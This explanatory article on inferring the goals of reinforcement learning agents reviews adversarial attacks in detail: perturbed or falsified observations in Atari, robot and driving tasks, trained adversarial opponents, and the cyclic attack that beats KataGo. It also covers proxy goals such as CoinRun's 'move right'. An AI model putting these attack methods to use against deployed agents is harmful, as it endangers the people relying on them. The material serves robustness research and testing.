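Suppose the cheese is three steps to the right of the junction and the discount factor is 0.9. A cheese-seeking mouse that sees the true maze earns $0.9^2=0.81$ from the junction. Now suppose the adversary shows the mouse a mirror image of the maze at the junction and the true picture everywhere else. The mouse steps left, sees that the cheese is on the right, returns to the junction and steps left again. The formula gives $V(\text{junction})=0.9\,V(\text{left})$ and $V(\text{left})=0.9\,V(\text{junction})$, so both values are zero. An observer would probably conclude that the mouse had broken down, although every move was correct for the picture it saw.

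A mouse that picked a direction at random at the junction would eventually reach the cheese. Zhang and colleagues give a similar example with three states, in which the best ordinary policy earns no reward under attack but a random one still earns some. They also prove that when an adversary can choose the worst $\nu$, there may be no memoryless policy that is best in every state.

Let $d$ be the most that a permitted substitute observation can change the probability of any set of actions. The loss of value is then at most $2\left[1+\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2\right]R_{\max}\,d$, where $R_{\max}$ is the size of the largest reward. With a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, this bound is $182d$. Total value can't exceed 10, so the bound is informative only if $d$ is below about 0.055. The bound is more useful as a guide to training, since it suggests penalising a policy for changing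 its action when the observation barely changes.

### Small perturbations in Atari games

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, ran the first such attacks on trained game-playing agents. They borrowed the fast gradient sign method from research on image classifiers. The attacker takes a measure $J$ of how far the network's output is from fully committing to its preferred action, and works out whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase $J$. Every pixel then changes by $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction:

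$$\eta=\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J).$$

A rough calculation shows why the optimised perturbation does so much more than noise. The agents received four frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. If the network's output were a weighted sum of these numbers, with weights of equal size, the harmful changes would add up to 28,224 units. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel, typically leaving a total of $\sqrt{28{,}224}=168$ units. The optimised perturbation would therefore have 168 times the effect.

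Huang and colleagues attacked agents trained with three algorithms on four games. With pixel values between 0 and 1, an $\epsilon$ of 0.001 often cut the score by half or more. Ordinary image files can't store a change this small because they round each pixel to one of 256 levels. The attacker didn't need the agent's own network, because perturbations calculated for one network also harmed others trained on the same game, though less severely.

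Those attacks changed every frame. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Hong and colleagues, 2017) attacked only when the agent strongly preferred one action, measured by the gap between the probabilities of its most and least preferred actions. In Pong, this gap is large when the ball is about to reach the paddle and small when the ball is far away. Across five games, attacking 25% of the time steps did as much damage on average as attacking all of them.

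Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *RL-Based Method for Benchmarking the Adversarial Resilience and Robustness*, trained an attacker to choose when to attack. The task was CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole for up to 500 steps. They assumed that each attack forced the worse of the two possible pushes, and seven to nine attacks were enough to make the agents lose about 490 of a possible 500 points. Most attacks came in the first few steps, which Behzadan and Hsu say contradicts an assumption by Lin and colleagues that attacks work best near the end. The contradiction is weaker than it sounds because the attacked episodes lasted only about ten steps, so there were no later steps to attack. Lin and colleagues also chose when to attack based on the agent's preferences rather than the time step.

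### Training an attacker

An attacker who chooses the most harmful picture at each step separately can miss the most harmful sequence. A false picture that does no immediate harm may send a robot to the edge of a drop, where the next false picture makes it fall. The attacker therefore has to weigh immediate damage against later damage, which is a reinforcement learning problem.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, spell out this problem. The attacker sees the true state $s$, and its "action" is the false state $\hat s$ that it shows the agent. Its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. Because the agent's policy is frozen, the attacker can treat it as part of the environment, with the dynamics

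$$\hat T(s'\mid s,\hat s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid\hat s)\,T(s'\mid s,a).$$

Any standard training method can then search for the worst $\nu$. The attacker has to run the agent's network many times but doesn't need to look inside it.

The results for Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, show how much the type of perturbation matters. The robot averaged 5,687 points without interference. With the same limit on the size of changes to its observations, it averaged 5,261 under random noise and −872 under the trained attacker. An earlier attack had left it almost motionless, with 268 points, while the trained attacker made it run the wrong way.

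When a robot runs steadily backwards, the consistent direction may come from the attacker rather than from another goal that the robot is competently pursuing. The attacker was rewarded for making the robot lose points, and it chose every observation to do that. Another experiment by Lin and colleagues supports this. They picked target states by taking random actions from a saved point in a game, then used a sequence of false pictures to lure the agent to them. In three of the five games, they succeeded more than 70% of the time when the target was less than 40 steps away. Because the targets came from random actions, the agents are very unlikely to have had the goal of reaching them.

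Even an agent with the right goal and no neural network can fail when an attacker changes what it observes. Zhang and colleagues (2021) describe a gridworld agent that looks up the best action for each square in a table. Because the agent relied on its reported position, an attacker who could misreport that position by one square could make it walk into a trap repeatedly. A policy that took its history into account earned nearly the full reward under the same attack.

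### What a flipped action shows

If an imperceptible change makes the mouse turn left at the junction, neither the goal of reaching the cheese nor the goal of reaching the corner explains the turn, because both call for turning right before and after the change. It is hard to think of a plausible goal that depends on whether each pixel is 0.1% brighter. The flipped action shows that the policy is sensitive, which is a form of brittleness. A large drop in score is not further evidence of a wrong goal. In the 2020 experiments by Zhang and colleagues, changing pixels by at most one level out of 255 took a Pong agent from a perfect 21 points to the minimum of −21, but that agent could have had exactly the right goal.

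However, the sensitivity may come from cues that are useful to the agent. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues suggested in 2019 that adversarial perturbations to image classifiers exploit real features of the training data that help predict the right answer but are too faint for people to notice. On this view, an agent whose action flips is responding correctly to a cue that the attacker has faked.

Korkmaz (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features across MDPs*, looked for these shared features in six Atari games. He calculated a harmful perturbation for one random frame and added it to every frame of another episode. Agents lost between 52% and 100% of the score they could lose, but at most 8% with random noise of equal size. Perturbations calculated in one game often worked in another, and some also worked on agents trained to resist attacks. In CrazyClimber,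 71% of the actions that changed became the same action, which might happen if the perturbation acted as a cue for that action.

This evidence only partly supports the reply. With a second method of calculating the perturbation, the losses ranged from 2% to 100%, which means many perturbations did not carry over from one frame to the rest. Also, a pattern that pushes the agent towards one action may not have been useful in training. Korkmaz proves that in a simple linear policy, under certain conditions, the weights for a bad action form a harmful direction, whether or not that direction predicts anything about the game.

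Even if the faint pattern is a useful feature, the agent may use it without pursuing it. Whether a mouse seeks cheese or the corner, it might recognise its goal by a texture that people can't see. To test whether the pattern is part of what the agent pursues, a tester could place it in different parts of the picture and see whether the agent travels to each place from several starting points. If it did, the pattern would be a proxy goal. Flipping single actions can't reveal this, because it doesn't show where the agent is trying to go.

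### Defended agents and natural changes

Training can reduce the sensitivity. When Zhang and colleagues penalised a Pong agent for changing its preferred action within $B(s)$, it still scored 21 under the attack that had reduced the ordinary agent to −21. An agent trained without the penalty, but with attacked frames added to its training data, still scored −21. In some tasks, the penalty also improved performance without an attack. For example, it raised a simulated humanoid robot's score from 5,271 to 6,624.

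Resistance to one kind of change doesn't guarantee resistance to others. In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, Korkmaz (2023) altered Atari pictures in ways that required no knowledge of the agent, such as changing their brightness, blurring them, rotating them slightly or shifting them by a pixel or two. These changes could do as much harm as optimised perturbations. In JamesBond, shifting the picture by one pixel removed 87% of the score an ordinary agent could lose, compared with 45% for an optimised attack.

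Agents trained to resist attacks sometimes did worse than ordinary agents. Over a wide range of brightness settings, one such agent lost almost all of its performance, while an ordinary agent was barely affected. Korkmaz's explanation is that attacks mostly add fine detail to a picture, so training against them doesn't prepare an agent for broad changes such as a shift in brightness.

How the agents compare depends on how their observations are changed, though. The table shows the share of the possible loss that each agent suffered in two games. SA-DDQN was trained with a defensive penalty from Zhang and colleagues' 2020 work, and RADIAL is another defence.

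| Game and change | SA-DDQN | RADIAL | Ordinary agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist, brightness and contrast | 88% | 96% | 97% |
| BankHeist, blur | 0.3% | 99% | 98% |
| Pong, compression artefacts | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Pong, blur | 81% | 90% | 100% |

Most of the agents failed almost completely at these settings, which leaves little room for one to do worse than another. The brightness experiment is more convincing because it varied the strength of the change. None of these results tell us about the agents' goals, because a mouse that had learned to ignore noise, blur and brightness could still walk to the empty corner every time.

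### Showing a coin that isn't there

Adding a false target to what the agent observes can help distinguish between goals that would otherwise lead to the same behavior. One attack by Huang and colleagues could change a few pixels by a lot instead of all of them by a little. In one Pong frame, the most harmful change added a second ball below the real one, and the agent chose a different move and lost the point. This is consistent with the agent following whatever looks like a ball, and it is far easier to interpret than a loss caused by invisible noise.

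Suppose a tester wants to know whether a frozen, memoryless agent seeks coins or the right-hand end of a T-shaped maze, where the coin always was during training. The agent trained on many layouts and is used to walking both left and right. The tester leaves the real coin at the right end but edits the image the agent sees, erasing that coin and drawing one at the left end. As a control, the tester instead draws a scrambled coin at the left end, with the same pixels in a different order. In a third version, the image has no coin. The table shows which way the agent should turn under four explanations.

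| Picture | Seeks coins | Seeks the right end | Seeks any small object | Confused by new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True picture | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Coin drawn at the left end | Left | Right | Left | Unpredictable |
| Scrambled coin at the left end | No clear prediction | Right | Left | Unpredictable |
| No coin | No clear prediction | Right | No clear prediction | Unpredictable |

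In a hypothetical test, the tester runs each version in 100 mazes, and the agent goes to the left end in 3, 88, 9 and 6 of them, in the order of the table. The drawn coin attracts the agent and the scrambled one doesn't, so coin-seeking is the best of the four explanations. If the scrambled coin had attracted it 84 times, the agent would probably be seeking any small object. If it had gone left about five times in every version, seeking the right end would be the better explanation.

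The tester should stop scoring when the agent reaches the drawn coin. In training, touching a coin ended the episode, so the agent has never seen itself stand on a coin while nothing happens. It may jitter or walk away, but neither would be strong evidence about its goal. The drawing must also stay in the right place as the view moves. If the agent has memory, the tester should draw the coin from the first frame, or it will seem to jump.

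If a tester edits a memoryless agent's observations to show a coin in a false location, the agent will act as if the tester had really moved the coin, until it gets there and finds no coin. In a simulator, moving the real coin is therefore simpler and avoids this mismatch. Editing the observations is more useful when the tester can't edit the world, or when the agent has other senses. If a robot's camera shows an object on the left and its touch sensor detects one on the right, the tester can infer from its next move which of the two it relies on.

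Hiding a target works best when the agent carries on as before. In the invisible-coin test described earlier, a CoinRun agent earned nearly the same reward whether or not it could see the coin, which is good evidence that it wasn't steering by the coin. A change in behaviour is harder to interpret. An agent that stops hitting a ball it can't see may still want to hit it. (Hiding an opponent is a control with a different purpose, which the next section explains.)

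### Checking saliency maps

Some researchers try to find out what guides an agent's behavior without editing anything. They use a saliency map, which highlights the parts of a picture that most affect the network's output. The map would highlight a coin whether the agent seeks coins, avoids them, or uses them as landmarks to find the end of the level, so a highlighted coin doesn't show that the agent wants it.

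Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2020), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested explanations of this kind by editing the state of Atari games. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, saliency maps had suggested that agents learn to aim at a tunnel through the bricks. If so, the highlighting should have followed the tunnel when the researchers moved it, but it didn't do so reliably. They concluded that saliency maps can suggest hypotheses but can't confirm them. A map that highlights the coin is therefore a reason to run the false-coin test.

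### Realistic edits since 2025

By 2025, the best defences could withstand fairly large perturbations. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this was mainly because the attacks hardly changed what the pictures showed. In a driving simulator, changing pixels by up to 15 levels out of 255 added visible noise but left every pedestrian in place. Their attack, SHIFT, uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to produce realistic pictures with different contents. One version removes the pedestrians from a crossing. Another shows the car an imaginary journey in which it has already passed the crossing. SHIFT got past every defence they tested and cut rewards by more than 50% in various environments.

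If SHIFT erases a pedestrian from the image a car receives, driving on is the right response whether the car's goal is to travel safely or just quickly, so it doesn't show that the car is indifferent to pedestrians. Adding a pedestrian to an image of an empty crossing would be more informative, because a car that never brakes for pedestrians it can clearly see is probably not trying to avoid them. Testers would still need to check that the car recognises pedestrians and brakes competently for other obstacles.

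Sun and colleagues call a picture realistic if it is close to a state that some policy could reach, and history-aligned if it could plausibly follow what the agent has already seen. These definitions are useful for designing such tests because a picture that meets both conditions is less likely to cause a breakdown just because it is unfamiliar. But SHIFT also steers its pictures towards those that make the agent choose poor actions, so a tester interested in goals should decide what to draw before looking at the agent's weaknesses.

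Defences haven't caught up with edits of this kind. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, published in November 2026, still trains agents against changes of limited size and explicitly excludes diffusion attacks. There may be no complete defence, since an agent that sees a perfectly realistic empty road cannot know that someone is standing on it. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that attacks used in training can make a task unsolvable if they are too strong and teach the agent little if they are too weak. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for agents that plan with a learned model of the world, notes that a defence can look strong under one test procedure and weak under another.

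Agents of that type blur the line between small perturbations and meaningful edits. Their world model has an encoder, which turns a picture into a compact code, and a predictor, which works out how the code will change after each action. Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models*, look for a small perturbation that gives the current picture the same code as a picture of some other state:

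$$\min_{x_{\text{adv}}} D\big(E(x_{\text{target}}),E(x_{\text{adv}})\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x_{\text{adv}}-x_{\text{real}}\|_\infty\le\epsilon.$$

Here $E$ is the encoder and $D$ measures the distance between two codes. They call the result state hallucination, because the agent then plans as if it were in the other state. They also prove that a better predictor can't fix this, because if two states require different predictions but their pictures have the same code, any predictor must be wrong about at least one of them. But training the encoder to resist perturbations made all four world models they tested considerably more robust.

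A tester could use the same method to study an agent's goal. The target picture would show the coin at the left end of the maze, and the perturbed picture would look unchanged to a person. If the agent then planned a sensible route to the left end, and did the same for coins in other places, it would have responded to the invisible change as if it were a coin. The tester would need to confirm that the codes for the perturbed and target pictures matched, and that perturbations of the same size, made using target pictures with no coin, left the route unchanged.

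## Changing the opponent's behaviour

A tester needs access to an agent's inputs to falsify what it observes. But many agents share their world with other players and observe what those players do, so a tester who controls one of those players can put the agent in strange situations just by playing strangely. An adversarial policy is an opponent trained to make one particular agent fail.

### Training an opponent against a frozen agent

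Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, introduced this method for two-player games. The next state of such a game depends on the adversary's action $a_\alpha$ and on the action $a_v$ of the tested agent, which they call the victim. As with the trained attackers in the last section, the frozen policy $\pi_v$ becomes part of the environment:

$$T_\alpha(s'\mid s,a_\alpha)=\sum_{a_v}\pi_v(a_v\mid s)\,T(s'\mid s,a_\alpha,a_v).$$

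Standard training can then search for the opponent that beats the victim most often. Unlike those attackers, an adversarial policy can change what the victim sees only by making moves that the game allows, so the victim receives only observations that the game can produce. For the victim, a new opponent is a change of dynamics, like the cat in the maze.

Gleave and colleagues used zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In a cooperative task such as driving, even the best possible policy may be exploitable, so a failure can be hard to interpret. In a zero-sum game, the adversary's results give a lower bound on the victim's exploitability, which is how badly the victim does against the opponent that is hardest for it. A loss by the adversary shows much less, because a stronger adversary may exist.

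### Four games between simulated robots

The victims were agents that other researchers had trained by self-play, in which an agent practises against versions of itself or its usual opponent. Each had trained for between 680 million and 1.36 billion steps. Gleave and colleagues trained each adversary for 20 million steps, rewarding it for a win and penalising it for a loss or a tie. They used four games:

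- In You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it.
- In Kick and Defend, two humanoids play a penalty shootout.
- In Sumo Humans, each of two humanoids tries to stay standing until the other falls.
- Sumo Ants is the same contest between four-legged robots.

In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary won 86% of games as the blocker, compared with 47% for a normal opponent. The adversary lay on the ground in a contorted position and never stood up, and the runner fell over without any contact between them.

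In Sumo Humans, the adversary loses at once if it falls, so it learned to kneel in the centre of the arena. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. The adversary won 62% and 45% of games against the other two victims, less than the best normal opponents did. It also did poorly in Sumo Ants. Gleave and colleagues suggest that agents are easier to attack when the adversary controls more of what they observe. A humanoid's joint positions take up 24 numbers, while an ant's take up only 15. But the four-legged ant is also harder to knock off balance, and comparing two body types can't separate these explanations.

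Gleave and colleagues tested whether any strange opponent would do as well as the adversary, using one that moved at random and one that applied no force. Both won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and the two sumo games. In Kick and Defend they won as many as 30% to 50%, so strangeness alone may explain many of the adversary's wins there.

The victims' activations support the same distinction. Gleave and colleagues fitted a statistical model to a victim's activations while it played a normal opponent, then measured how probable its activations were against other opponents. The adversary produced the least probable activations, but those from the random opponent were only slightly more probable. Both opponents were very unfamiliar by this measure, yet in most games only the adversary won often, because it had learned particular positions that disrupted the victim.

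### Hiding the adversary from the victim

The adversary might still have won by getting in the runner's way. To test this, Gleave and colleagues made a masked victim, which had the same policy, but its observations always showed the opponent in a typical starting position. The table shows how often each opponent won in You Shall Not Pass.

| Opponent | Runner sees the opponent | Runner is masked |
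|---|---|---|
| Normal blocker | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

With its view of the opponent masked, the runner did worse against the normal blocker but won 99% of games against the adversary. The mask didn't change the adversary's policy or the physics of the game, so if the adversary had been winning by physical obstruction, the masked runner should have done at least as badly as the unmasked one. The runner's losses must therefore have come from how it responded to seeing the adversary.

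The masked runs also show that the task was solvable and that the runner had the skill to reach the line with the adversary present. They don't show whether seeing the adversary is enough to make the runner fall. A tester could find out by playing back the adversary's recorded joint positions to a runner alone on the track.

Gleave and colleagues then trained the runner further against the adversary, which cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. When the runner trained only against the adversary, it lost its ability to play against the normal blocker. When it trained against both, the normal blocker's win rate rose from 48% to 57%. New adversaries beat both retrained runners at least as often as the first adversary had beaten the original, but they won by lying on the ground and tripping the runner. Physical contact caused these losses, so the result of the first masked test doesn't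 apply to them, and a tester has to repeat that control for each new adversary.

### Attacks on KataGo

The simulated robots played worse than people would, so their weaknesses might have been due to limited skill. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) therefore attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. A player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling its last liberty, an empty point next to the group.

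KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search uses both to examine possible continuations. Visits per move measure the amount of search. Wang and colleagues gave their adversary a similar search, but it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary trained first against early versions of KataGo without search, then against later versions with more search.

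The first adversary won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. It lured KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, and the adversary lost all of the next 1,000 games. They then trained a second adversary against the patched program, using about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's training.

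This adversary used what Wang and colleagues call a cyclic attack. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds and captures the ring. The adversary won 97.3% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, where KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million visits, it still won 72% of 50 games.

The adversary plays Go so badly that human amateurs can beat it. This matters because a program that beat KataGo by being better at Go would reveal no particular flaw. One of the researchers, a strong amateur player, learned the attack from the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

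### Attempts to train the weakness away

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new network using only 32 visits. But after more training, the adversary won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits, still with a cyclic attack.

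Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later networks and two other defences. The first was nine rounds of training KataGo against the latest adversary, then the adversary against the improved KataGo. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The table shows the results of cyclic attacks. Its figure for the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI.

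| Victim | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

These figures show that no defence removed the weakness, because each left an opening for a new cyclic attack. They do not show that KataGo got weaker between 2023 and 2024, since each victim faced a different adversary and some adversaries had more training than others. The defences did make attacks harder to find. After the nine rounds, KataGo could beat all the earlier adversaries at higher visit counts, and a separately trained adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096.

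Tseng and colleagues also found a "gift" attack, which does not involve a ring. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, then cannot recapture because of a rule against repeating earlier positions. The attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits but worked less well when KataGo searched more.

KataGo itself adopted a transformer design in 2026. AI Sensei, a Go analysis service, says in its announcement *Transformers are here* that the new network makes fewer mistakes in complicated fights. That is an improvement in ordinary play, and the results from Tseng and colleagues' transformer are a good reason to test it against newly trained adversaries.

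### Opponents in more recent work

Researchers have since used adversaries to compare training methods. In *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a new opponent trained against frozen agents from several methods and eventually won more than half its games against each of them. Agents that had trained against a varied pool of opponents were generally harder to exploit than one trained in a single-player setting. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) tested successive versions of Solly, a program that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker. As Solly's self-play training continued, the average gain of new opponents trying to exploit it fell to about 0.25 units per round. Both results are lower bounds on how exploitable the agents are, since a better opponent might have won more.

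Other work changes what the adversary may do. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attacks the victim through neutral agents in a shared environment and rewards these agents whenever the victim fails its task. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents MADRID, which searches for game situations that expose an agent's weaknesses and does not train an opponent.

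Unrestricted adversaries can win in ways that say little about the victim, especially in cooperative tasks. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) therefore requires the adversary's policy to be a best response to some possible partner:

$$\min_{\pi^M} U_{\text{victim}}(\pi_\alpha,\pi_v)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \pi_\alpha\in BR(\pi^M).$$

Here $U_{\text{victim}}$ is the victim's expected return, $\pi^M$ is the partner's policy and $BR(\pi^M)$ is the set of best responses to it. The search changes the partner, which in turn changes the adversary. A driver who rams other cars would qualify as an adversary only if ramming were the best way to drive with some partner. So when the victim fails against an opponent that meets this condition, it has failed against behaviour that would be sensible with some partner.

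### A gap in competence or a mistaken concept

The simplest reading of these losses is that the victims lacked a skill. We can learn little about the runner's goal from its falls, as with the falls after robot handovers. KataGo's own estimates support this reading. In games it lost to the cyclic attack, it typically put its chance of winning above 99% until shortly before the capture, often just one move before. It ignored the threatened ring while predicting a win, as we would expect from a program that plays to win but misjudges the position.

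Even a failure that looks purposeful may reflect the adversary's aims, as with the robot that an attacker made run backwards.

Another reading is that the attack shows what KataGo had learned instead of the concept of a safe group. David Wu, KataGo's creator, explained how this could happen in a comment on the post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. A convolutional network passes information between neighbouring points, one layer at a time. It could count a group's liberties by having each stone pass on a running total. This works for a line or a branching group, but in a ring the total can travel all the way round, so the network may count the same liberties twice. A ring with five liberties might then look as safe as a group with ten.

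Wu estimated that fewer than 0.1% of ordinary games contain large rings of this kind in groups that aren't already safe, so training did little to push the network towards a better method. He also found that KataGo's misjudgement often disappeared when he broke the ring but kept the position's other important features. Wang and colleagues compared two positions that differed by a single stone, which completed the ring in one of them. The network's activations were similar up to its 25th layer, then differed sharply in a few channels of the 26th. Training against cyclic attacks changed the same channels in a similar way.

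The transformer's losses are evidence against the part of Wu's explanation that depends on convolutions, but the lack of training examples could affect both designs. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) discusses a similar concern that programs trained by self-play, as KataGo is, can become champions without learning the overall structure that perfect play requires. Tseng and colleagues conclude that leading Go programs "fail to represent" cyclic shapes, which amateurs easily learn to recognise.

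This second reading explains more than the first because it predicts which positions will cause trouble. However, a mistaken concept is different from a proxy goal. KataGo may use a faulty liberty count to predict whether it will win without trying to increase the count for its own sake. Shah and colleagues' tuning test of capability doesn't settle which of the two KataGo has, because a little tuning protected it from one adversary but not from cyclic attacks in general.

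### Tests that would separate the readings

To test for a mistaken concept, a tester could build many pairs of positions. In each pair, the group would have the same number of true liberties and the same prospects, but would form a ring in only one position. If KataGo misjudges the rings and plays the other positions well, neither unfamiliar boards nor poor fighting skills can explain the difference. The tester could then vary the number of liberties on the ring. If Wu's explanation is right, KataGo's error should change with that number as double counting predicts.

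A test for a proxy goal needs positions that KataGo evaluates correctly. Suppose it can either save a large group with many liberties and lose the game, or give up the group and win. The position has no ring, and KataGo's estimates correctly identify the winning choice. If it repeatedly saves the group, it may be pursuing liberties or large groups for their own sake. If it gives up the group, it probably uses the liberty count only to predict wins.

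The tester can also correct the faulty estimate and see what KataGo does next. For example, in a position where KataGo can still rescue its ring, the tester can replace the relevant activations with those from the matching position without a ring. If KataGo's estimate becomes accurate and it then defends the ring, it had neglected the ring because of the misjudgement. If the repair fails, the result is harder to interpret, because the edit might have damaged other information.

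A motionless opponent is more useful than an adversary for testing the runner, because the runner copes well with it. If the tester suspects that the runner's goal is to get past its opponent rather than to reach the line, the tester can place the motionless opponent behind the runner at the start. It would support the suspicion if the runner turned round and went competently to the opponent, and count against it if the runner ran straight to the line.

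Changing the opponent's behaviour can give a language model a reason to act differently. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested buyers against sellers who begged for a higher price or insulted them. Against insulting sellers, a model trained to bargain kept more than three times as much of the available gain as the strongest general-purpose reasoning models. It also did much better against begging sellers. A general-purpose model that pays a begging seller more may be bad at bargaining, or it may be trying to help someone who seems desperate. Sympathy is a less plausible explanation when the model pays more to a seller who insults it.

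A tester could separate these explanations by varying the seller's need and manner independently. One seller would calmly mention a serious need for money, and another would plead just as hard as in the original test but admit to having plenty of money. A buyer that pays more to the first is responding to need, while one that pays more to the second is giving way to pressure. The tester would also include a calm seller with no special need, to check that the buyer can bargain competently without need or pressure.

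## Changing how the world responds to actions

Besides changing the opponent, a tester can change where an agent's moves lead (the dynamics) by making the floor slippery, delaying the agent's commands, opening a wall, or making an outcome happen whatever the agent does. These changes are harder to interpret than a moved object because the agent may have no way of knowing that anything has changed.

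### Visible and hidden changes

Changes to physics, such as lower friction or a heavier load, alter what nearly every action does. Execution faults occur after the agent chooses an action but before it takes effect. Action noise adds a random error to each command, delay makes each command take effect late, and dropout skips some commands. Changes to routes, such as blocking a corridor or making a wall passable, affect only certain places.

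A simple delay can make a competent agent look confused. Suppose a memoryless mouse is in an open room with cheese six squares to the right and four squares up. It normally walks right until it is below the cheese and then climbs, which takes 10 moves. If every command takes effect one step late, the mouse overshoots the column, turns back, overshoots on the other side, and zigzags upwards, taking 18 moves. Its goal hasn't changed, and each command was correct for what the mouse saw when it chose it.

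Blocking a route shows the difference between visible and hidden changes. In one example maze, a short corridor and a long one both lead to the cheese. If the tester blocks the short corridor with an ordinary wall, a mouse that can navigate new layouts should take the long one. If the barrier is invisible, a memoryless mouse walks into it, sees the same picture again and keeps pushing until time runs out. It would do this whether it was seeking the cheese, the corner or anything else beyond the barrier, so we learn almost nothing about its goal from this failure.

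A mouse with memory can notice that it has stopped moving and try another way, but only if the fault lasts long enough to learn from. *OmniPiano* (2026), a benchmark in which simulated hands play the piano, lets the tester vary gravity and friction either once per episode or at every step. The agent can learn much more from its early movements about the later ones when friction stays constant than when it changes at random at every step.

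A tester who wants to learn about an agent's goals should therefore use changes that the agent can perceive and has learned to handle. If the mouse trained on both firm grey floors and slippery blue ones, the tester can make the floor near a pit blue and slippery and see what the mouse will risk slipping for. If the slippery floor were unmarked, the mouse couldn't see the risk, and the result would depend mostly on luck.

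### The permeable wall in CoinRun

A hidden change can still be informative if the agent has a chance to respond to its effects. Moving the coin in CoinRun had shown that the agent wasn't pursuing it, but at least two proxy goals remained possible. The agent might have been trying to reach the wall at the end of the level or just to move right. If the wall is solid, the agent ends up pressed against it in either case.

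Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to test whether the agent's goal was to reach the wall or to move right. An agent whose goal was to reach the wall should have stopped there or come back after passing through. In all 114 runs where the agent reached the wall, it went through and continued to the right. We can therefore be 95% confident that it would stay at the wall less than 3% of the time under these conditions.

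The critic had learned something different. In a typical run, its estimate peaked around step 35, when the agent was just left of the wall. The coin had usually been there during training. The policy then moved the agent past that spot.

The comparison of 950 images had already shown that a visible coin made no significant difference to the critic's estimates at any stage of a level. The researchers also mapped which pixels influenced the estimates, and these maps highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin. The comparison is better evidence because the maps, like other saliency maps, did not establish whether the coin mattered.

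The designers intended the agent to get the coin, the critic learned to value the end of the level, and the policy learned to move right. Langosco and colleagues call the policy's goal "a non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". The mismatch between the critic and the policy is surprising because the critic's estimates guide the policy's training, and the two share the layers that process the picture. But a frozen policy doesn't use the critic's estimates when it acts. A tester who inferred the agent's goal from those estimates would have wrongly predicted, every time, that the agent would stop at the wall.

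Entering the wall is not strong evidence by itself. An agent that wanted to touch the wall might press against it and fall through by mistake, because it has no memory and nothing in its training taught it that walls can be permeable. Its behaviour after that is more informative, because it could turn back. Here the evidence favours "move right", although the far side of the wall is unfamiliar and the agent gets little practice at returning in levels that run from left to right. To check this, a tester could start the agent just beyond a solid end wall and see whether it goes back to the wall. The tester would also need levels where an obstacle forces the agent to go left briefly, to confirm that it can.

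### What it means to adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. A company that sets its prices to maximise profit is an agent, because it would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

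Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it goes where it intended only 75% of the time and slips the other way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

$$0.75\times 0.9+0.25\times 0.1=0.70,$$

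and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.30. Now suppose the ice gets worse, and the mouse slips the wrong way 75% of the time. The two chances swap, so a mouse that knows about the ice should choose left in order to end up on the right. If it does switch, its choice depends on what its moves lead to.

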